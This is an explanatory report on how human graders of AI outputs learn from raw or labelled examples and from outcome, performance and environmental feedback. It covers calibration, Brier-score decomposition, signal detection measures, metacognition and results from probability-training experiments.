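# How Labelled Examples and Outcome Feedback Affect Human Graders of AI Outputs

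## What graders are asked to do, and how their accuracy and self-knowledge are measured

Human graders judge whether an AI model's output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code, is good or correct. Developers train models on these verdicts, evaluators use them to score models, and organisations that deploy AI rely on graders to catch its mistakes. Grading is hard because graders often know less about the subject than they need to judge the answer. One possible remedy is to show them examples, with or without the correct verdicts, or to tell them after each judgement whether it was right. Whether this helps depends on the ability measured, because graders can get better at spotting wrong answers without getting better at knowing when to doubt their verdicts, or the reverse.

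In the simplest task, the grader sees a question and a model's answer, then decides whether the answer is correct and how sure to be. In a pilot study for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), two language models answered 300 factual questions and stated a probability that each answer was correct. Two people then labelled 180 of the answers, with a third to settle disagreements. They judged 141 of them correct or incorrect (in nearly all the other cases, the model had declined to answer). The researchers used the labels to compare rules for adjusting the models' stated confidence. A set of adjusted rules did better than the raw figures when answers were labelled by an automatic match against a reference answer, but worse when people labelled them. With a cut-off of 0.5, the adjusted rules accepted 28.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 2.8 more wrong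 ones. Human labels are the standard in a design like this, so any mistakes in them carry over into the conclusion.

Graders' confidence matters in practice when a team can get second opinions on only some of its verdicts, say a tenth. The team will want to recheck the doubtful ones, and it has to rely on the graders to identify them. If graders are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, rechecking the verdicts they doubt will find no more errors than rechecking verdicts at random.

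### Five kinds of information

Suppose a grader has to judge a model's answers to medical questions. Someone who wants to help could offer any of the following.

- Raw examples: the grader reads twenty of the model's answers before starting, with no sign of which are correct.
- Labelled examples: the grader reads the same twenty answers, and each carries its correct verdict.
- Outcome feedback: the grader accepts an answer about a drug dose, and the screen then shows that the dose was wrong.
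- Performance feedback: after a hundred judgements the grader sees a summary, for instance that of the answers they called 90% likely to be correct, only 70% were.
- Environmental feedback: an instructor explains that this model's wrong answers tend to give one exact figure where the textbooks give a range.

The three feedback terms come from research on probability judgement. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) distinguish feedback on the judge's general record from feedback on the thing being judged. Their example of the latter, environmental feedback, is telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. Unlike both of these, outcome feedback covers one judgement at a time.

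These categories overlap in practice. A grader who keeps count of the outcomes can build a rough performance summary, and one who compares labelled examples may work out without an instructor what marks a wrong answer. Outcome feedback, unlike raw examples, requires somebody to already know the right verdict. It usually comes from gold items, which have a known correct label and which a platform mixes into the ordinary work to test or train its graders.

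### Telling good answers from bad, and knowing how far to trust oneself

Discrimination is how well a grader's judgements separate good outputs from bad ones. Calibration is how closely the grader's stated probabilities match how often the judgements are right. If a well-calibrated grader gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80 of them will be correct. A grader can have one ability without the other. Stone and Opel borrow an example from Liberman and Tversky, in which a doctor gives a 50% chance of a boy before every birth. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, because about half of babies are boys, but the predictions don't discriminate at all between the births of boys and girls.

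Overconfidence is the amount by which a grader's average stated confidence exceeds the share of their judgements that are correct. A negative value means the grader is underconfident. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or to reject outputs, regardless of how well the grader can tell good from bad. Metacognitive sensitivity ("metacognition" means thinking about one's own thinking) is how well a grader's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones.

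The literature uses "discrimination" in two senses. Stone and Opel use it to mean telling apart two states of the world, such as a correct answer and a wrong one. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list it as another name for metacognitive sensitivity. AI researchers also use the second sense. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of language models that mark answers, "discrimination" means how well a model's confidence separates its right marks from its wrong ones.

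The two meanings can give opposite results for the same person. Suppose a well-calibrated grader gives every answer either a 75% or a 25% chance of being correct. This grader can tell better answers from worse. But if each judgement is restated as a verdict with a confidence attached, the 75% answers become "correct, 75% sure" and the 25% answers become "wrong, 75% sure". Confidence is then the same for every answer, so a measure based only on confidence shows no discrimination. Stone and Opel give the same warning using the example of a doctor, and for that reason had their participants state the probability of an event in the world. In this report, "discrimination" means only telling good outputs from bad.

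### The Brier score and its parts

The usual single score for probability judgements is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Take $N$ answers. For answer $t$ the grader states a probability $p_t$ that it is correct, and $y_t$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared gap between the two:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

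Lower scores are better. A grader who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

A single number hides what the grader is good or bad at. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the answers by the probability the grader gave them. Say the grader used $K$ different probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_K$, gave probability $P_k$ to $n_k$ answers, and $o_k$ of those were correct. Let $\bar{o}$ be the share of all $N$ answers that were correct. Then

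$$B = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{outcome variability}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\left(P_k-\frac{o_k}{n_k}\right)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k}-\bar{o}\right)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

Weather forecasters call these terms uncertainty, reliability and resolution. ("Reliability" misleads newcomers, since a large value is bad.)

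Outcome variability depends only on the batch of answers, not on the grader, and peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are correct. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) shows how it can distort a comparison. Diagnostician A scores 0.13 and Diagnostician B scores 0.23, so A looks better, since lower is better. But 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's, so outcome variability was 0.09 for A and 0.2475 for B. Subtracting it leaves 0.04 for A and −0.0175 for B, which shows that B was more skilled. A grader who checks a strong model has the same unearned advantage as A. If 90% of the model's answers are correct, a grader who says "90%" every time scores 0.09 without reading any of them.

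Suppose two graders judge the same 100 answers, half of them correct. Grader A gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct. Grader B gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 35 are correct, and 10% to the other 50, of which 15 are correct. Each answer adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to A's total, so A's average score is 0.25. B leans the right way on 70 answers, which add $0.1^2 = 0.01$ each, and the wrong way on 30, which add $0.9^2 = 0.81$ each. B's total is 25 over 100 answers, so B also scores 0.25. B separates correct from incorrect answers fairly well, which A doesn't do at all, but B's overconfidence cancels the whole benefit.

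| Grader | Stated probabilities | Share correct at each | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 90%, 10% | 70%, 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 20 points |
| B with better calibration alone | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B with better discrimination alone | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 10 points |

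B can improve the score to 0.21 by sorting the answers as before but saying 70% and 30%. B can instead improve it to 0.17 by still saying 90% and 10% but sorting better, so that 40 of the first 50 answers are correct and only 10 of the rest are.

Siegert's derivation makes the parts more intuitive. Calibration error is how much a grader's score would improve if the grader replaced each stated probability with the true frequency of correct answers at that probability. For B, this is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. Discrimination is how much better that corrected score is than the score from always stating the overall share of correct answers. Grader A always states that share, so B's discrimination is also 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04.

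A calibration graph plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of answers at that probability that were correct on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal. B's points are at (90%, 70%) and (10%, 30%), and the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Better calibration alone would move the points horizontally onto the diagonal, while better discrimination alone would move them vertically, away from the 50% of answers that were correct overall.

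In practice, learning seldom moves the points in only one direction. Suppose that B, already well calibrated at 70% and 30%, attends a lesson on the subject. B now sorts the answers into groups that are 80% and 20% correct, but gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%. The Brier score improves from 0.21 to about 0.18, but overconfidence rises from zero to 15 points, which the score alone would not reveal. Stone and Opel found that students who had heard a lecture on art history also discriminated better but became more overconfident.

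In the last row of the table, B's calibration error fell from 0.04 to 0.01 and overconfidence halved, even though B gave exactly the same confidence ratings as before, because the answers had become easier for B. This is one side of the hard–easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard items and less so, or underconfident, on easy ones. In Stone and Opel's summary of earlier work, people are overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80–100% of the time, with the best calibration in between. So when graders become less overconfident after training, they may have learned to judge their own reliability, or only learned more about the subject. To tell which, researchers have to look at items of different difficulty, because graders who have only learned the subject should become underconfident on the easy ones.

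The two indices also have technical problems. Stone and Opel note that a grader who uses more distinct probabilities gets a higher discrimination score even with no gain in ability. In the extreme case, every answer gets its own probability, and the formula gives a perfect discrimination score whatever the grader said. Researchers avoid this by grouping the probabilities into a few bins, though Siegert points out that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the original score. Calibration error is affected by random variation in stated confidence, which flattens the calibration graph and can make graders look overconfident when they are not. Stone and Opel therefore put more weight on the plain overconfidence figure, which does not depend on sorting answers by stated probability.

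### Accepting, rejecting and response bias

Many graders accept or reject an output without stating a probability. The standard tool for analysing such verdicts is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in studies of perception, such as hearing a tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

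Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the model. Each answer leaves the grader with some inner impression of how right it seems. Correct answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. The grader accepts whatever exceeds a certain level, the criterion. Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

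$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The first quantity, $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers leave. It is 0 for a grader who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. The second, $c$, measures response bias by locating the criterion. It is negative when the grader leans towards accepting answers and positive when the grader leans towards rejecting them.

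Training can make a grader stricter without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a grader might accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones before training, then 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones afterwards. The grader now accepts half as many wrong answers, but on a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, their accuracy is 70% both before and after. Sensitivity ($d'$) stays at 1.10, and only the criterion ($c$) changes, from −0.29 to +0.29.

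On an unbalanced set the same change would look like a gain or a loss in skill. If 90% of the answers are correct, the grader's accuracy drops from 78% to 62%. If 10% are correct, it rises from 62% to 78%. Percentage correct is therefore a poor guide to what graders have learned unless the mix of answers is known and fixed. The share of errors caught is worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, observes that scoring only the caught errors "rewards suspicion", and recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors. (There the "hit" is a caught error and the false alarm is a true statement that the checker changed. Swapping the roles in this way leaves $d'$ alone and reverses the sign of $c$.)

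Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, report a shift of this kind among 290 people. The participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither Brier scores nor $d'$ differed significantly between the conditions, but participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. Their criterion $c$ was significantly lower than that of people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34. People who knew more about the task had higher $d'$ but did not differ in criterion. The evidence for unchanged discrimination is weaker than the evidence for the shift, since each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, and the study could easily have missed a small difference in $d'$.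 All groups also improved in $d'$ from training, where they received feedback, to the test, but the study had no group without feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

Small batches also cause a problem for $d'$. If a batch contains ten wrong answers and the grader rejects them all, $F$ is 0 and $z(F)$ is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count of accepted answers and 1 to the total, which here makes $F$ 0.5/11, or about 5%. The measure also assumes that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width. If they do not, $d'$ changes with response bias, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no verdicts alone cannot show whether the assumption holds. Graded ratings can test it, because each point on the rating scale serves as a possible criterion and yields its own pair of $H$ and $F$. The curve through those pairs is the receiver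 operating characteristic, or ROC. The area under it measures discrimination whatever the criterion, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

That area equals the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which the grader would pick the correct one. Choosing the better of two answers is a very common grading job. For the grader with a $d'$ of 1.10, the share is 78% both before and after the training. A choice between two answers involves no criterion, so the result measures discrimination alone, as long as the grader has no preference for the answer on the left or the right. It can't show whether the grader would have accepted both answers.

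### Confidence in one's own verdicts

Grader B, who said 90% or 10%, was in effect giving 100 verdicts with 90% confidence each, and 70 of them were right. B was as confident in the 30 wrong verdicts as in the 70 right ones, so B had no metacognitive sensitivity. Better calibration would not change that. If B had said 70% and 30% instead, B's confidence would have matched B's accuracy, but B still would not have known which 30 verdicts to recheck.

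Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case. A person gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Their average confidence is 86%, so they are overconfident by 26 points. If a grader showed this pattern, a team that knew about it could catch every mistake by sending each verdict given with 80% confidence to a second reader. Although badly calibrated, such a grader is far more useful than the calibrated B for deciding what to recheck.

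Researchers can measure metacognitive sensitivity by applying signal detection methods to a grader's confidence in their own verdicts. Fleming and Lau call judgements about the world "type 1" and judgements about one's own accuracy "type 2". A type 2 hit is high confidence in a right verdict, and a type 2 false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. A grader who is highly confident in 49 of 70 right verdicts and 9 of 30 wrong ones has a type 2 hit rate of 70% and a type 2 false alarm rate of 30%. With a finer confidence scale, one can draw a type 2 ROC curve and measure the area under it, as with type 1 judgements.

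The type 2 area tends to rise as a grader gets better at telling good answers from bad, even if their self-monitoring has not improved. A grader who is guessing gets half the verdicts right by luck and has no way to tell which ones. As discrimination improves, the grader has more evidence on which to base their confidence. One correction is meta-$d'$, the value of $d'$ at which a person with ideal self-monitoring would produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing it by the grader's actual $d'$ gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the verdict is lost by the time the grader rates their confidence.

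Metacognitive sensitivity also differs from metacognitive bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence. Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), counts well over 50 studies from the past fifteen years in which people were more confident in one condition than in another but no more accurate. In most of the studies that made an image stronger overall without making the choice easier, people became more confident.

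No available measure avoids these difficulties. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets. Response bias and metacognitive bias affected them only weakly, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people were tested in another session. The measures also need a lot of data. When Rahnev altered 2% of the confidence ratings so that they tracked accuracy less well, the average drop in the measures was about a third of their normal random variation in blocks of 50 judgements, and about equal to that variation in blocks of 400. A study that collects 50 verdicts from each grader could easily miss a modest change in self-knowledge.

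## What theory predicts each kind of information can teach

A grader can improve by learning which features mark a bad output, where to set the threshold for accepting one, or how much confidence to report. If the grader of medical answers learns that this model's invented drug doses are oddly exact, their discrimination improves, because they have a new way to tell wrong answers from correct ones. If they learn that they accept too many doubtful answers, they can become stricter, which changes their response bias. If they learn that they are right only 70% of the time when they feel "90% sure", they can report 70% instead, which improves their calibration.

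People can change a threshold or a number by deciding to. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) distinguish the criterion, which people can shift deliberately, from the sensory processing behind their sensitivity, which they do not control. Graders of text have more room to improve than people doing perceptual tasks because they can learn new warning signs, but learning them takes longer than deciding to be stricter.

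A grader can improve in any of these ways and still, like grader B, not know which verdicts to recheck. To raise their metacognitive sensitivity, they would have to learn where their judgement is weak. For instance, they might learn that their verdicts on drug doses are little better than guesses, while those on anatomy are nearly always right.

### What each kind of information contains

| Information | Features of bad outputs | Threshold | Number for certainty |
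|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | Only if bad outputs visibly stand apart | No | No |
| Labelled examples | Yes | Yes, if the mix matches the real work | Only if the grader guesses first |
| Outcome feedback | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Performance feedback | No | Yes, if it counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately | Yes |
| Environmental feedback | Yes | Only if it includes how common bad outputs are | No |

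From twenty unlabelled answers, a grader learns how the model writes and how much its answers vary, but not which are wrong. That can be enough to identify the wrong answers when they form an obvious group. In a 1999 experiment by Ashby, Queller and Berretty, people sorted 800 lines into two categories without feedback. Everyone found the best rule when the categories differed only in length or only in angle, but nobody did when the rule combined the two. Fluent wrong answers are unlikely to differ from correct ones in such a simple way.

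With labels, the grader can compare wrong answers with correct ones and see how common the wrong ones are. This helps them set a threshold, but only if wrong answers are as common in the examples as in the real work. If half the examples are wrong and only a tenth of the real answers are, the grader will probably become too strict. The best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the grader can't learn from the labels. A grader who just reads the labels learns nothing about their own reliability, because they have made no judgements to check.

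Outcome feedback adds the grader's own verdict to the label, so in principle the grader can learn everything from it. Performance feedback, such as a calibration graph, can show graders that they are overconfident, but not what to look for in the next answer. Environmental feedback gives graders the warning signs directly but contains nothing about the graders themselves, and their confidence may then rise faster than their accuracy, as it did among Stone and Opel's students after the art history lecture.

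### How many outcomes a grader needs

Suppose a grader is right 65% of the time and receives feedback on 20 verdicts. The standard error of a proportion $p$ estimated from $n$ outcomes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20}} \approx 0.107$$

so the grader's observed hit rate will typically be within about 11 points of the true one. If their average confidence was 85%, they are overconfident by 20 points, or nearly two standard errors. They have a fair chance of noticing.

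A grader who wants to know their accuracy at each of seven confidence levels has only about three outcomes per level, which raises the standard error to about 28 points. With three outcomes, the observed hit rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the grader couldn't distinguish a 20-point gap at one level from chance variation. The grader would need about 140 outcomes to know the hit rate at every level as precisely as the overall one.

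The grader may only want to know whether the more confident half of their verdicts is correct more often than the less confident half. If the true hit rates were 75% and 55%, and each half had ten verdicts, the difference between the observed rates would have a standard error of about 21 points. The grader could easily see no difference, or one in the wrong direction.

Features are at least as hard to learn this way. Suppose a quarter of answers give an oddly exact figure, and 60% of those are wrong, compared with 30% of the rest. In 20 answers, the grader sees about five with exact figures and 15 without, so the 30-point difference has a standard error of about 25 points. The grader also doesn't know in advance which feature to watch. If they considered ten equally common but irrelevant features, about two would show a gap that large by chance.

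These figures are for a grader who remembers every outcome and starts with no knowledge of the subject. Real graders forget, which makes learning harder, but they can learn a lot from a single correction if they understand why the answer was wrong.

### Learning from unreliable signs

Psychologists have studied how people learn from such imperfect signs since the 1950s, mostly using Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model the judge can't see the truth directly and has to infer it from cues, each of which goes with the truth only some of the time. For a grader, the cues might be an exact figure, a missing source or a contradiction between two sentences. The lens model equation, in the form Tucker gave it in 1964, breaks down how well the judgements match the truth:

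$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$r_a$ is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements, which indicates how consistently the judge applies a rule. $G$ is how closely the judge's rule matches the best one. $C$ covers any useful information the judge uses that these weighted sums miss. If $C$ is zero, a grader with $R_e = 0.8$, $G = 0.9$ and $R_s = 0.7$ achieves a correlation of about 0.50. If the grader applied the same rule with perfect consistency, the correlation would be 0.72.

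The equation suggests that outcome feedback could do harm when cues are noisy, because even a good rule then sometimes gives the wrong answer. A grader who changes the rule after each wrong answer lowers $R_s$, and may also lower $G$ by abandoning a good rule for a worse one.

Hammond's group in the United States and Brehmer in Sweden ran long series of experiments on this kind of learning, known as multiple-cue probability learning. In a typical task, the participant sees three numbers, predicts the length of a line and then sees the true length. Klayman (1983), in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, sums up thirty years of results by calling people "absolutely terrible" at it. He describes a study by Hoffman, Earle and Slovic in which the best possible correlation was 0.94, but the average participant reached only 0.21 after 200 trials with outcome feedback. Participants in such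 studies rejected correct hypotheses and went back to ones they had already rejected. Brehmer's explanation was that people lack a way of thinking about chance. Telling them that chance is involved does not seem to be enough, since Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, found that people who knew the task was probabilistic still did not adopt a suitable strategy.

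These results depend heavily on the task. Hoffman's cues had wavelike relations to the line's length, which few people would guess. In another experiment that Klayman cites, the answer simply rose with each of two cues, and people passed 0.70 out of a possible 0.80 within 60 trials. Klayman's 12 students also learned, over about ten hours, to predict where a moving point would stop on a screen. They had to discover four of the six relevant cues themselves, and they improved mainly by adding new valid cues to their rules, although some kept believing in an irrelevant one. But they did most of this learning while designing their own tests, which a grader who only receives labels cannot do. In the two studies of *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, 36 students also used outcome feedback to find cues that nobody had pointed out.

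People learn more reliably when someone tells them how the cues relate to the truth. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor suggested that this task information improved judgement, rather than information about the judge. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested the idea on 133 students who predicted how many games baseball teams would win. Students who received task information did better than those who received no feedback. Information about their own use of the cues did not help, either alone or when added to task information. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, reached the same conclusion after pooling lens-model studies. The version published in 2008 covered 249 task environments.

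Outcome feedback teaches slowly partly because of noise, and partly because people can learn from an outcome that a judgement was wrong but not which cue misled them. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, which can include information about the task and about the person judging. When the wording of the task gave no hints, people with cognitive feedback did better, even though the cues predicted the answer perfectly.

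This research supports using environmental feedback to teach discrimination. It provides little evidence about confidence, because the studies usually measure how well predictions match the truth. Performance feedback could therefore still improve calibration, even though information about the judge did not improve the baseball predictions.

### Reading the label first or guessing first

Labelled examples and outcome feedback can present the same items and labels in a different order. Research on category learning compares the two directly. In observational training, people see the label and then the item. In feedback training, they see the item, guess its category and then see the label.

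In 2002, Ashby, Maddox and Bohil taught people to categorise lines that varied in length and angle, either by showing them the label first or by having them guess before seeing it. When people could put the rule into words, such as "short lines are A", the two methods worked about equally well. When they had to combine length and angle in a way that is hard to describe, they did better by guessing first. The researchers explained this with a theory of two learning systems. One tests verbal rules and can use a label whenever it appears. The other gradually links what people see to a response, and needs the reward of being right to come after that response. On this theory, a grader could learn "check for a missing source" from labelled examples, but would need practice with feedback to learn to recognise subtly wrong answers.

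Edmunds, Milton and Wills questioned this explanation in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*. The verbal rule in the 2002 experiment used one dimension and the other rule used two, so the verbal task may have been easier. They had 80 people learn either a verbal rule that used both length and angle or an equally difficult rule that was hard to put into words. Guessing first was better for both rules, by a similar amount. Both training groups pressed a key on every trial, so the advantage did not come merely from responding. It may come from having to commit to an answer before seeing the label.

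It would be easy to apply this to grading by hiding the labels on the examples until the grader has guessed. The grader would then also learn something about how often they are right. They should also have time to think about each label once they see it. *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and colleagues, 2004) found that people learned verbal rules less well when a memory task interrupted them. It is uncertain whether any of this carries over from categorizing lines to grading paragraphs of text, since a grader sees far fewer examples and each has many more features.

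### When feedback misleads

The same share of wrong labels can do more damage when some fall on clear examples than when most fall on borderline ones. In *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Vucovich, 2016), 80 people sorted striped discs into two categories, with a best possible accuracy of 80%. For half the participants, the discs that broke the rule were mostly close to the boundary between the categories, where people tend to be unsure. For the other half, the researchers switched the labels of a random 20% of discs, including very clear examples. In the last 100 of 600 trials, the groups with exceptions near the boundary were 73% correct on an easy rule and 68% on a harder one. The groups with random exceptions were 57% and 58% correct, and most people in them showed little or no sign of learning.

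For gold items, this suggests that careless labels on obvious answers are worse for learning than disputed labels on borderline ones. When a label arrives late, the grader may have forgotten what led to their verdict or how sure they were. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that noisy or delayed feedback also obstructs learning for people who work with AI, as does a lack of visible features that predict the right answer.

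Accurate feedback can also mislead. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. The two settings match in a kind environment, apart from random error, but differ systematically in a wicked one, where more experience may not help. As an example of a wicked environment, the paper describes a manager who hires only people with high test scores and so never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed.

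A grader is in the same position if only accepted answers get a later check. Suppose half of 100 answers are correct and a strict grader accepts 20, of which 18 are correct. The grader sees a 90% success rate. But 32 of the 80 rejected answers were also correct, so only 66 of the 100 verdicts were right. The feedback gives the grader no reason to be less strict.

Missing feedback doesn't always do harm, however. In the experiments in *Constructivist Coding*, people who learned from selective feedback performed no worse, apparently because they used their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they didn't see. If graders do the same, their performance would depend on what they assume about the answers they rejected.

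Hogarth and colleagues also describe environments in which judgements change the outcomes. An early twentieth-century doctor in New York became known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear, by feeling patients' tongues. The diagnoses came true because the doctor's hands were spreading the disease. Something similar could happen when a majority vote of graders sets the "correct" labels for gold items. If most graders miss the same kind of error, the feedback will mark their wrong answers as correct. A more ordinary mismatch arises when developers update the model, because graders who learned the old model's typical mistakes may look for the wrong signs.

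### Confidence and attention to feedback

Even good feedback helps only graders who pay attention to it. In *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues had people learn which of two mouse buttons went with each of two pictures. Participants knew that the feedback was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy levelled off about four trials before their confidence did. As their confidence kept rising, being falsely told that a correct choice was wrong lowered it less and less.

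Some of this is rational, because people who already have good evidence should not change their minds over one unreliable signal. But participants gave feedback too little weight, and increasingly so as each block went on. Their answers best fitted a model in which feedback was right only 60% of the time. Recordings of brain activity also showed a weaker response to feedback when confidence was higher. In another experiment, people could pay to see the outcome. When they stopped paying correlated with when their confidence levelled off (0.52), but hardly at all with when their accuracy did (0.09). Once they had stopped, they rarely asked again.

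Ben Yehuda and colleagues regard this as a useful feature of learning. In their task it mostly was, because by then people were choosing correctly more than 90% of the time. It would be less useful for an overconfident grader with 65% accuracy. If the same tendency holds for graders, those who most need correction will pay the least attention to feedback, especially if they can choose whether to look at it.

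### Predictions

If this reasoning is right, experiments on graders and on similar tasks should show the following.

- After a few dozen verdicts with outcome feedback, overall overconfidence and response bias should shrink before discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity improves. An early gain in metacognitive sensitivity with no gain in discrimination would count against the arithmetic above.
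- Raw examples should help little unless bad outputs are visibly different.
- Environmental feedback should improve discrimination faster than outcome feedback does, but the gain should fade when the model starts to make different mistakes. Confidence may rise along with discrimination, or faster.
- Performance feedback should reduce overconfidence without improving discrimination. If graders respond by lowering every rating, they should become underconfident on easy items.
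- Graders who guess before they see each label should learn at least as much about the outputs as those who read the label first, and more about themselves.
- Where feedback is optional, confident graders should use it less, whether or not they are accurate.

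## Experiments that train people's probability judgements

### Examples with and without labels

An experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1977 directly compared labelled examples with raw ones. People judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples, and how likely they were to be right. Everyone first studied ten similar samples, which were labelled with the writer's continent for only one of the two groups. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reported the results in advance. The group with labels got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group without, which got 51% right, about what guessing would give. The group without labels had also studied ten samples, and apparently learned nothing from them, although Stone and Opel describe it as having had no such training.

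Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, made the same comparison on five kinds of material, using tasks they thought nobody could learn. They expected labels to raise confidence without raising accuracy, for two reasons. People who know how something turned out tend to believe they could have predicted it. People can also nearly always find a rule that fits by chance when there are few examples and many features.

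| Task | Correct, with labels | Correct, without | Overconfidence, with labels | Overconfidence, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting: European or American | 77% | 53% | −2.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Ulcers: malignant or benign | 76% | 59% | −6.1 | 1.4 |
| Share prices: up or down | 49% | 44% | 15.0 | 22.9 |
| Horse races: which of three won | 42% | 39% | 18.8 | 26.0 |
| Children's drawings: Europe or Asia | 54% | 52% | 12.6 | 15.4 |
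| The same drawings, with a warning that the task might be impossible | 58% | 46% | 5.4 | 17.1 |

Ten labelled handwriting samples raised accuracy by about 20 points in one task, and eight labelled ulcer cases did the same in another. People learned faster than one would expect if they had to discover weak cues by counting, and the materials help explain why. Every handwriting sample contained the same short Latin sentence, so people could compare the samples letter by letter. The ulcer cases were artificial and had only seven signs, several of which pointed clearly to the diagnosis. Graders have a much harder job when they compare twenty answers to twenty different questions.

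On the other tasks, people with labels learned little or nothing and remained overconfident. Fischhoff and Slovic had predicted that labels would make overconfidence worse, but the labels did not, because people without labels were already so confident. Their average confidence was about 65% on almost every task, whatever their accuracy. In the version with a warning, the researchers told people they could answer "50%" for every drawing, but only 6 of 76 did.

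This is worrying for anyone who prepares graders by showing them marked examples. If the examples do not reveal what separates good outputs from bad, the graders have no way to notice that they have learned nothing. (The comparisons are not perfectly clean, because people joined a group according to which date suited them, and chance did not decide.)

### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

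In the handwriting experiments, labels brought people's confidence into line with their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) attributed this to the hard–easy effect rather than to the labels teaching people how far to trust themselves.

Their argument starts from how little people adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a task. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared 16 of their own experiments and part-experiments in which people chose between two answers. Average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two rose together (correlation 0.91), so people did notice that some tasks were harder, but they adjusted their confidence less than half as much as they should have. People who adjust this little are overconfident when 51% of their answers are correct, but their confidence is about right when between 70% and 80% are. The labels raised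 people's accuracy from the first level to the second by teaching them about handwriting, so their confidence could become about right without their learning anything about themselves.

Knowing a subject well did not seem to improve people's calibration either. The same researchers gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% of each set right, and their calibration was the same on both.

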